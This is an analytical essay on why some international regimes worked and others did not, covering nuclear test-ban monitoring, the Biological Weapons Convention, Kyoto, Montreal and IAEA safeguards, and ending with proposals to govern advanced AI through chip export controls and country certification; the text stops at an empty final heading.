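A nuclear test is much easier to detect than a tanker emptying its tanks, because seismometers can pick up a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, in 1996 and have built a worldwide network to detect violations, but the treaty is still not in force.

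The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 but has never had inspectors. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions but gave them little reason to join or stay. Each lacked a condition that one of the more successful regimes created.

### Seismology before the test ban

In September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion that released no radioactive material. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission at first said instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, the official figure rose to 3,700 km. The new figure relied on a recording from Alaska that was doubtful because it showed many other signals of similar size on the same day.

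Experts met in Geneva in 1958 to determine whether anyone could police a nuclear test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring posts, which would have identified about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to check the rest on the ground. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year, while American experts expected 100. Nobody built the network, and a 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments took almost 30 more years to agree on a full ban.

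In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international monitoring system. Two Swedish researchers had argued that occasional meetings would achieve nothing without a continuous programme. The group included scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and neutral countries.

At first, analysts at each station read the time and strength of every signal from the seismogram and sent the numbers by telex over weather services' links. A worldwide trial in 1984 tested this method. A second trial in 1991 added the full recordings, which need far more capacity to transmit. For the third trial, the group ran a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, from January 1995 to February 2000, with help from more than 50 countries. Its analysts catalogued 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day. The centre then passed its software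 to the treaty's permanent data centre in Vienna.

### What the network detects

The permanent system uses four kinds of station. These figures come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published by the body that runs the network and prepares for the treaty to take effect:

| Stations | What they detect | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
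| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

The network is planned to have 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories, 14 of them certified. It has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. In February 2013, 94 seismic and two infrasound stations detected the third test, and member states had an alert more than an hour before North Korea announced it, according to IPS.

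Very small tests are harder to detect. A 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries warned that explosions below one kiloton were difficult to detect, especially if the tester muffled them. Instruments have improved a lot since then, but a seismic signal still can't prove that a small explosion was nuclear. The treaty therefore provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force. Until then, its inspectors cannot investigate President Donald Trump's accusation that Russia and China have conducted tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny it.

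The test ban regime nonetheless created its own means of verification. No international verification system existed in 1976. An official body then designed and tested one, and the treaty's preparatory commission built it. Better computers and communications helped, but alone they would not have given every member state the same data. Most of the design work came before the treaty, so governments did not need a binding agreement to start preparing for one.

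### A veto for each of 44 states

The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. ENN's *Seismology in the service of peace* explains that these states all had nuclear reactors in 1996. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, including 35 of the 44 (CTBTO, 2026). The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

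The rule has a reasonable purpose. China might not want to give up testing while India could continue, and Pakistan has the same worry about India. But the rule gives every state on the list a veto. If each of the 44 had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, and they decided independently, the chance that all would ratify would be about 10 per cent (0.95 to the power of 44). Their decisions are not really independent, which can make matters worse. If Pakistan is waiting for India, India for China and China for the United States, the US Senate can hold up all four countries.

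Other treaties avoided this problem. To enter into force, the NPT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of global consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Both treaties could start without the most reluctant governments, and their members could put pressure on those governments later.

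India opposed the test-ban text in 1996, partly because the treaty could not enter into force unless India ratified it. The disarmament conference worked by consensus, so negotiations there ended in August without agreement. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts. The vote allowed the treaty to be adopted over India's objection, but it could not make India ratify it.

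A seismologist quoted by ENN says that confidence in the monitoring was crucial to concluding the treaty, which is plausible because governments had argued about detection since 1958. But doubts about detection do not seem to have been the main obstacle to ratification. If they had been, the remaining states should have become more willing to ratify as the stations opened, yet the Senate has not voted again and Russia has moved away from the treaty.

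CTBTO credits the treaty with a norm against nuclear testing. Countries carried out more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996 and have carried out ten since, and only North Korea has tested in this century. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, because it made a new test look like a breach even if the state had not ratified it. But the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, so some of the restraint came before the treaty. The restraint may also be weakening, as Lederer reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

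The network also needs continued support. Much of its equipment is ageing, but member states froze the organisation's budget in cash terms for 2026 and 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) says funding problems now threaten the monitoring.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

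One of those five, the Soviet Union, helped draft the convention and then violated it by secretly expanding its weapons programme on a huge scale. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no international inspector had the right to investigate. Defectors eventually exposed the programme (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

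In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a binding protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks stopped. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, blame "major powers" in the plural, and some other governments were indeed happy to let Washington take the blame.

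### Can anyone verify biology?

Those who think the convention is unverifiable point out that microbes multiply. The IAEA can look for a missing 8 kg of plutonium because a state cannot grow more from a speck. With enough nutrients, bacteria that double every 30 minutes could grow from one milligram to one kilogram in ten hours. A state could therefore keep almost nothing between inspections, and counting its stock would not reveal a plan to make a weapon later.

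The equipment is also ambiguous, because a factory can use the same fermenter for a vaccine or a weapon, and can sterilise it before a visit. Even the pathogen may be legal, because the convention prohibits pathogens only when a state has no permitted purpose that justifies their type and quantity. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the "general purpose criterion" and notes that it will also cover pathogens nobody has yet discovered. States would find it very hard to evade the ban by inventing something new, but inspectors would have to judge what a laboratory intends to do with its samples.

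Nobody knows how well verification of the Biological Weapons Convention would work, because governments never built the means to do it. Chemical plants can make both pesticides and nerve agents, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since 1997. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of another, and Wasil and colleagues report that the other cannot refuse. In 1958, experts disagreed about whether they could tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, but decades of research and trials, three of them worldwide, largely settled the matter. Government experts studied 21 possible measures for the biological convention in the early 1990s, but nobody followed this with comparable trials.

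Inspectors have also had one notable success. In the 1990s UN teams found that Iraq had imported tonnes more growth medium, the nutrient for culturing bacteria, than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not explain this, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents. It still denied having put them into weapons, and admitted that only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected. The inspectors had in effect done a material balance of the nutrient instead of the microbe. But the Security Council had imposed their powers on a defeated country, and few governments would accept such powers voluntarily.

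The reply is persuasive for large programmes. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and regular visits would have made it much harder to hide. But the reply is weak for a small team in a legitimate laboratory, which inspectors could easily miss. The tanker rules worked because ships had to carry large equipment with only one plausible use, and nobody has found an equivalent for biology.

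The biological regime falls short on the four-part test earlier than the test ban does. It lacked verification at the start and had no provision or body that could plausibly have produced any. It may still have contributed to a norm. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. However, the United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and many armies doubted they could control such weapons in battle.

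### The working group in 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven topics. The group can adopt recommendations only by consensus. At its February 2026 session, participants generally agreed that the review conference due in 2027 should create another group to examine compliance and verification. Half a century after the convention took effect, its members are negotiating whether to start formal talks on inspecting one another.

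Countries disagree even about what those discussions should cover. The United States wanted to concentrate on the convention's basic prohibitions, while others wanted to include every provision, including the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. In August the United States also questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Iran and Russia have objected to other parts of the report. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), export controls remained deeply contested because some countries want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse it.

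By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, but they may abandon any agreed paragraph if they don't accept the whole. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The technology will keep advancing while they negotiate. The group's chair opened the August session by citing reports that artificial intelligence had designed viruses not previously seen in nature.

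### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to cut their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. It set no limits for developing countries. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would spare developing countries or seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

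The Kyoto Protocol did not need every major emitter to ratify, so it could take effect in 2005 without the United States. But its members had little to fear from missing their targets. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. If it emitted 100 million tonnes too much, its next limit would be 130 million tonnes tighter. But governments negotiate their own limits, so it could demand one 130 million tonnes looser to begin with, or refuse to accept a new limit at all. Barrett has long argued that the penalty therefore works only if the offending country agrees to it.

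Canada avoided its target by withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they had risen far above that level. In December 2011 its government gave a year's notice of withdrawal, saying that compliance would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign permits. Canada left about two weeks before the first commitment period ended and faced no penalty. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no limits for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set limits for that period did not take effect until its last day.

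Most countries that kept their Kyoto targets met them, but some of the targets required very little. Russia only had to keep its emissions from rising above their 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed. Like the Helsinki sulphur protocol, Kyoto partly set limits that countries had already met.

### Barrett's comparison with Montreal

Barrett attributes much of the difference between the ozone and climate treaties to enforcement. The Montreal Protocol cut off trade with outsiders, so a state could lose a market by staying out. Kyoto had no such clause, which on Barrett's account could have given countries a reason to join. A country outside Kyoto could keep its exports and might even gain some, as factories moved away from the countries with limits.

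Others reply that a trade clause worked for CFCs because giving them up was cheap. CFCs brought DuPont only about 2 per cent of its revenue, whereas fossil fuels supplied more than 80 per cent of the world's energy in 1997. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. In his figures for Montreal, the benefits were about 170 times the cost.

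In the earlier example of a tipping point, joining cost a state 6 and staying out could cost it up to 10 in lost trade. If joining costs 15 instead, a state does better to stay out even when every other state has joined, so there is no tipping point. To get the state to join, the parties would have to pay it more than 5 or find a cheaper substitute.

A trade clause would also have been harder to apply than it was in the ozone treaty. Nearly all manufactured goods are made using fossil fuels but don't contain them, and the ozone treaty's parties had given up on restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The European Union's carbon border levy shows that governments can charge importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and a few other materials, but doing the same for a laptop would be far more complicated.

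The reply seems right about 1997, when a Montreal-style clause would probably have provoked a trade war with the United States before it changed American energy policy. But cost does not excuse the weak penalties, which let Canada leave without penalty. Nor was cost fixed, since the price of solar power fell by more than 80 per cent in the decade after 2010. Kyoto may have encouraged some of the European subsidies that helped, but national policies, above all in Germany and China, explain the fall at least as well. We therefore cannot credit Kyoto with creating cheap solar power in the way that we can credit Montreal with creating CFC substitutes.

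### What the failures rule out

No single instrument would have made all three regimes work. Inspectors would have added little to Kyoto, because everyone could already see that Canada was over its limit. A trade penalty for breaking the Biological Weapons Convention would have been useless while nobody could establish who was breaking it. Trade pressure might persuade Egypt to ratify the test ban, but it is hard to imagine a coalition that could apply it to the United States, Russia and China together.

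The failures also give reason to doubt that governments will accept limits once scientists can verify them. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although satellites and sensors kept improving. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable.

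The technical work did not require trust, though a binding agreement may. Soviet and American seismologists kept designing their network through the early 1980s, when relations between their governments were dreadful, and had a tested system ready when those relations improved. Their work shortened the argument over whether a test ban could be policed, but it gave the nine remaining governments no new reason to want one.

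## What made the created conditions last

Some created conditions survive a change in politics better than others. Russia and the United States helped design the test-ban monitoring network and have since threatened to resume testing, but the stations still work. In Iran, by contrast, inspections have largely stopped, although the safeguards agreement remains in force.

The table compares them. The years are approximate because they depend on what one counts as working. For example, the years for the norm against seeking nuclear weapons run from 1968 to about 1980, when new programmes became rare.

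| Missing condition | Instrument | Who could start it | Who paid | Years until it worked | What later weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide membership of the ozone treaty | Trade bans and the Multilateral Fund | United States, European Community, Japan | Rich countries | 5 to bring in China and India, 22 for every state | Smuggling and secret production inside member states |
| Usable CFC substitutes | Binding limits that parties could tighten quickly | The same governments | Producers and their customers | About 8 | Some substitutes warm the climate |
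| Inspectors able to account for declared nuclear material | IAEA safeguards agreements | Exporters of reactors and fuel | IAEA members, mainly richer ones | About 20 | Secret programmes, lost access in Iran |
| Ability to find undeclared nuclear work | Environmental sampling, Additional Protocol | UN Security Council, IAEA Board | IAEA members | 1 for the first finding, 6 for the protocol | States can decline the protocol or refuse entry |
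| Norm against seeking the bomb | NPT, backed by alliances and sanctions | United States, Soviet Union | States that gave up the option | About 12 | Neglected disarmament, quarrels among nuclear powers |
| Tanker rules that officials could check | Required equipment, detention in port | United States, through its ports | Shipowners | Under 10, after two decades of failure | Crews who bypass equipment |
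| Detection of nuclear tests | Expert group, then a monitoring network | Governments with strong seismologists | Member states | About 25 | Ageing stations, frozen budget |

### Using power before it fades

A few governments could start most of these regimes without waiting for everyone else. According to the Climate Leadership Council, the first 46 countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol included all the major producers of the chemicals it restricted. DeSombre explains that this matters for a trade ban because producers outside the treaty could supply other outsiders and form their own trading bloc.

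The founders would eventually have lost control of the market. By one estimate from the time, India and China would be using a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. If the founders had waited until then to offer money, the two countries could have formed the rival bloc or asked for far more. Nuclear exporters did lose some of their power this way, when Pakistan refused additional checks once it could make its own reactor fuel. A strong starting position therefore helps most if the founders use it early to get something more durable, such as membership.

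*Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) concludes that success seems to require a coalition of influential states that will lead at the start and push again at critical moments, but not a single dominant country. The tanker rules do not fit this view easily, because they depended so much on American pressure. Kyoto suggests that a coalition may not be enough. European governments helped bring the protocol into force without the United States, but they could not control American emissions.

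### Starting small and adding penalties

The ozone treaty began by requiring countries to halve their use of some chemicals, and IAEA inspection began with small reactors. Both regimes later required much more. But a regime that starts modestly can also stay weak, as the Biological Weapons Convention did.

Nuclear arms control is harder to interpret. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the superpowers, reduced their missile launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues report that it would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. START, signed in 1991, cut warheads by 40 per cent, but Downs and colleagues doubt that it was as demanding as it looks, because the Soviet system that had built up the weapons was disappearing. If they are right, SALT II may have contributed little to START.

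World trade is a better example of deliberate tightening. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments made much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they set up the World Trade Organization and made approval of sanctions automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper commitments would have been impossible without this protection against cheating. The ozone treaty's parties similarly attached a trade ban to each new set of controls.

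Even automatic penalties need some continued support. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, so the body could no longer hear cases after December 2019. A government that lost a dispute could then stall the ruling by appealing.

### Who had reason to defend the rules

Companies selling CFC substitutes wanted governments to keep the limits, and the Multilateral Fund gave some of them another reason to support the treaty. Rich countries had paid in more than $847 million by early 1999, and much of the money bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in those countries, according to DeSombre. A government that cut its contribution would therefore have reduced orders for its own exporters.

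Those who gain from a regime may also resist changes to it, as DuPont did when it opposed early limits on HCFCs. In the late 1990s China made 90 per cent of the world's halons. As developing countries became the main producers, they could demand more money, and Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out until more funding arrived.

A rule can last without private gain. Tanker owners gained nothing from separate ballast tanks, yet the rule requiring them has lasted. One reason is probably that an owner who has already paid for the tanks saves little by not using them. Barrett (2024) also credits positive feedback, in which each country that joins increases the pressure on others. More than 99 per cent of oil is now shipped according to MARPOL's specifications.

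### Counting is not enough

*From Particles to Policy* argues that a quantity outsiders can measure has often turned political disputes, even between adversaries, into manageable coordination problems. The ozone treaty, for example, limits the production and consumption of particular chemicals rather than setting a target for the thickness of the ozone layer. A government can control its factories' output, but it can't control the ozone layer alone.

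In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) concludes from the history of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that effective controls have mostly focused on physical assets, because knowledge and software are much harder to govern.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited warships, which are physical assets that anyone could count, but foreign governments could not go aboard and measure them. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced, and the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Even good measurement is not enough to keep a treaty in force. New START limited weapons that both sides could count and inspect, and it still lapsed without a successor.

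### Shocks and time

The discoveries in Iraq made stronger safeguards possible because an inspectorate already existed and governments had evidence from the war that it was missing something. The biological regime gained no inspectors after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, because it had no inspectorate to improve and the Soviet government could deny what had happened.

Even an enormous shock may take years to produce an institution. The IAEA opened 12 years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

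The agency then had more than a decade to practise before it had to track the nuclear material of whole industrial countries. This was partly luck, since making a bomb was slow and expensive. A regime for a technology that spreads faster would have less time to learn. Regimes also don't necessarily get stronger with age. Young describes how Europe's air pollution regime started slowly and became more effective, while the one for North Pacific fur seals worked for a time and then declined.

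### Conditions that need continued consent

Near-universal membership under a trade ban largely sustains itself. In the earlier example, once every other state has joined, a state that leaves saves 6 and loses 10 in trade. It has no reason to leave unless the treaty becomes much more expensive or the others stop applying the ban. They have little reason to stop, because the ban also protects their own firms from competitors outside the treaty.

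Access for inspectors is different, because a government has to grant it again at every visit. Suppose a government would gain 6 by keeping inspectors out of a site and lose 20 if other states punished it. Since 6 is 30 per cent of 20, it lets the inspectors in only if the chance of punishment is above 30 per cent. That chance depends on whether other governments agree and are willing to bear the cost of sanctions. A quarrel on the Security Council can push it below 30 per cent even if the treaty, the inspectors and the site stay the same.

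The IAEA let states reject individual inspectors and gave Japan and Euratom special terms. These concessions looked like weaknesses, but they may have kept inspection going. Young's findings help to explain why. Because enforcement between states is weak, regimes that need their members' active participation over many years also need those members to regard the rules as fair. Evidence on environmental treaties does not show that making a rule legally binding improves compliance.

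Other created conditions fall between these two. Nobody can uninvent a CFC substitute, but some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 when they thought they wouldn't be caught. A port can detain a tanker without asking the country where it is registered. Seismometers can detect a North Korean nuclear test without North Korea's permission, but other governments still have to host the stations and pay for them.

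The norm against seeking nuclear weapons depends more on states' continued consent than its age suggests. A state that leaves the NPT does not automatically lose its trade, because powerful governments decide case by case whether to punish it. South Korea and Japan would have less reason to stay in the treaty if they stopped believing that the United States would protect them.

### Were the problems already ripe?

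Perhaps these regimes succeeded because they took on problems that governments were ready to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* argues this about the ozone treaty. The harm was easy to explain, scientists agreed on the cause, reasonable substitutes were available, and most countries expected to gain more than they paid, so cooperation was much easier than it seemed. Downs and colleagues add that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before countries ratified the treaty. On this view, the created conditions in the table would largely have appeared anyway.

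One way to test the objection is to compare regimes that faced problems of different difficulty. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) discusses a project that divided 14 regimes into components and phases, which gave 37 usable cases. The cases covered subjects such as ozone, oil pollution from ships and nuclear non-proliferation. Researchers rated how malign each problem was (how far states' interests conflicted), how well people understood it and how capable the regime was.

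Regimes did much worse when the parties' interests conflicted and the problem was poorly understood, but conflict alone was not decisive. A highly capable regime facing a well-understood problem with little conflict had a 95 per cent chance of significantly improving behaviour. A weak regime facing a very poorly understood problem with conflicting interests had about an 11 per cent chance.

That gap does not show how much the regime's own capacity contributed, because the difficulty of the problem and people's understanding of it also differ between the two figures. The raters also knew how each regime had turned out, which may have made the solved problems look easier and the successful regimes look more capable. The 37 cases come from only 14 regimes, so a few famous ones could strongly affect the results.

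Young goes further and says that design often matters more than how hard a problem is. States on generally friendly terms have managed Atlantic tuna badly, while Cold War enemies created a successful regime for Antarctica. The example is less convincing than it sounds, because neither superpower had much to give up in Antarctica, whereas fishing fleets lose income whenever governments lower a catch limit.

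Comparisons within a single problem are stronger evidence because they hold more of its difficulty constant. DuPont resumed its abandoned search for CFC substitutes once it expected regulation, and tanker owners obeyed the equipment rules while ignoring the discharge limits. Ripeness can't easily explain these differences, though American pressure partly explains both. Ripeness better explains the start of the NPT, which the superpowers wanted for their own reasons.

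The objection also assumes that a regime cannot change how ripe a problem is. If regimes are most likely to fail on hard problems that are also poorly understood, research can make those problems easier to solve. Breitmeier and colleagues report that regimes often improved knowledge of the problems they addressed. The ozone treaty's expert panels improved knowledge of what substitutes would cost, and seismologists improved knowledge of how to detect nuclear tests, though the test ban is still not in force.

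### Waiting for an opening or making one

Knowledge alone is not enough to get inspectors admitted. Wan and colleagues think verification also needs a political opening, based partly on mutual trust, and ask whether governments can "manufacture that window rather than wait for it". Yet they say the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. With full trust, those adversaries would have had little need for inspectors. They needed only enough trust to expect the other side to admit inspectors and keep to the agreement.

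Fear seems to have contributed at least as much. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, states accepted IAEA inspection because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. The paper quotes Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. The Soviet Union did drop its opposition to safeguards soon after that crisis, but it seems to have worried mainly about West Germany. Fear of a particular rival may therefore have mattered more than fear of nuclear war in general.

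Wan and colleagues cite the ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, as an example of a process that governments can start themselves. UN talks on conventional weapons worked by consensus, so any state could block them. In 2007 a group of governments began separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, and Wan and colleagues say using the weapons now damages a country's reputation.

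The United States, Russia and China did not sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. The convention relies mainly on members' own reports and has no inspectorate. The Oslo Process therefore shows that willing states can create a treaty, and perhaps a norm, without the great powers, but not that they can get inspectors into a great power's military sites.

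The openings that led to intrusive inspection came mostly from events that no negotiator controlled, such as the Soviet reforms of the 1980s and the war over Kuwait. But negotiators could control how much they had ready. The opening after the Cold War lasted roughly a decade. The IAEA already had trained inspectors and tested methods, and it finished its main reforms in that time. Negotiators on biological weapons had no inspectorate to build on and were still working on their protocol when the opening closed.

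## Could trade restrictions and shared benefits hold an AI agreement together?

Governments that want an agreement on advanced AI could prepare its incentives before a political opening arrives. They could deny chips and customers to states that stay outside, and offer members money, computing capacity or access to models. The Montreal Protocol combined threats and payments in this way, and most of its provisions have a rough counterpart for AI:

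| Montreal provision | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No exports of CFCs to non-parties | No sales of advanced chips to non-parties | China already makes some of its own |
| No imports of CFCs from non-parties | No AI services from non-parties | Anyone can download an open-weight model |
| No imports of goods containing CFCs | No imports of devices or programs with a non-party's model inside | A modified model is hard to trace |
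| No imports of goods made with CFCs (dropped in 1993) | No imports of goods designed or made with a non-party's AI | The finished goods show no trace |
| Discouraging exports of technology for making CFCs | No exports of chipmaking machines | Non-parties develop their own |
| Exemption for non-parties that comply | Chips for any state that meets the standards | Someone has to check |
| Multilateral Fund | Money, computing capacity or models for poorer members | Free models make the offer less valuable |

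### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need to hold its AI developers to agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. The plan borrows from the international bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

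After a transition period, a country might also have to enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Trager and colleagues say this would reverse the usual problem of coordinating enforcement, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. The ozone treaty likewise required its members to impose trade bans. But the threat of restrictions has to be believable. If the United States ignored them, the other members could punish it only by giving up American chips and AI services, and few of them could do without these.

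Regulators could most easily block AI services that foreign companies sell, because contracts and payments leave records. Goods made with AI are much harder to block. A finished program may show no sign of which model wrote it, just as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs showed no trace of the solvent.

Governments could avoid this problem by restricting goods based only on where they come from. For example, they could ban all software from an uncertified country, regardless of who or what wrote it. But as more firms use AI, such a rule could come to cover almost everything the country exports, making it about as provocative as a trade clause in the Kyoto Protocol would have been. An AI version of the compromise that the ozone treaty's parties reached in 1993 would cover devices and programs that contain an uncertified model, but not products that the model had helped to make.

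### An NPT for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes restricting access to chips rather than markets. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for the largest training runs and check that countries follow them. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would forbid members to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Members would track the chips in a register, which could begin with reports from only six companies.

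Belfield models the chip agreement on Article III of the NPT, which allows parties to export nuclear material and equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. The chip agreement would be stricter in one respect, because exporters would look at how the whole country regulates AI, whereas nuclear exporters could supply a single safeguarded reactor in a non-party such as Pakistan.

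Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would build the most advanced models together. The three plans ask for different things:

| Plan | Members give | Members get | Who polices it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Minimum standards at home, restrictions on uncertified countries | Open trade in AI goods and chips | National regulators, checked by an international body |
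| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Rules for large training runs, tracking of chips | Permission to buy advanced chips in large numbers | An international agency and the chip-exporting states |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Money, chips, energy and talent | A share in decisions and in the resulting models | The partners themselves |

Under a proposal called "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to states that stayed out (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

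The plans are less definite about benefits for poorer countries than about chips. Permission to buy advanced chips does little for a government that cannot pay for them or has nowhere to put them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors used for AI. Trager and colleagues propose that the new organisation monitor companies for states that lack the staff to do so, and that it share safe AI technology. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI.

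Rich countries set aside $240 million for the first three years of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which only had to pay the extra cost of doing without certain chemicals. Belfield expects the data centres for training the most advanced models to cost billions of dollars each, and eventually hundreds of billions. A fund the size of Montreal's could pay for poorer countries to use models trained elsewhere, but they would still depend on the countries that trained them.

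### Who controls the supply

Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield contrasts this with advanced AI chips, where many steps in production depend on one to three companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The other important suppliers are in Japan and South Korea.

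Five governments could therefore start a chip ban alone. Outsiders to the ozone treaty stood to lose more as each new member joined, but a state that these five refused to supply would immediately lose nearly all its imports of advanced chips. The ban would also leave most electronics trade unaffected, since Belfield estimates that only about one chip in 400,000 is this advanced. Stockpiling would help an outsider only briefly, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

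The founders' share of the market is also large. The United States alone had about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites. The United States, the European Community and Japan together had about the same share of CFC use in 1986. But China, the country that the other members would most want to bring in, had the second-largest share of AI computing capacity, at about 15 per cent.

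China can make up for part of the gap. Gomes notes that developers who cannot get the best chips have a reason to use larger numbers of weaker ones. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, working under the American export restrictions, released R1, a model it said rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese company Huawei also makes AI chips that can run Chinese models. This shows that China can partly replace American chips, but because running a finished model is easier than training one, it does not yet show that China can do without them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments put a fully Chinese supply chain years, if not decades, away.

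Smuggling adds to China's supply of chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The US Department of Justice had broken it up by December 2025. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a much larger estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thinks enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

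Control over chips also provides leverage only while the best AI needs enormous numbers of them. Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms became far more efficient or if adding computing power stopped improving models. Nuclear exporters face less of this risk, because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb.

### Why denial is different from an inducement

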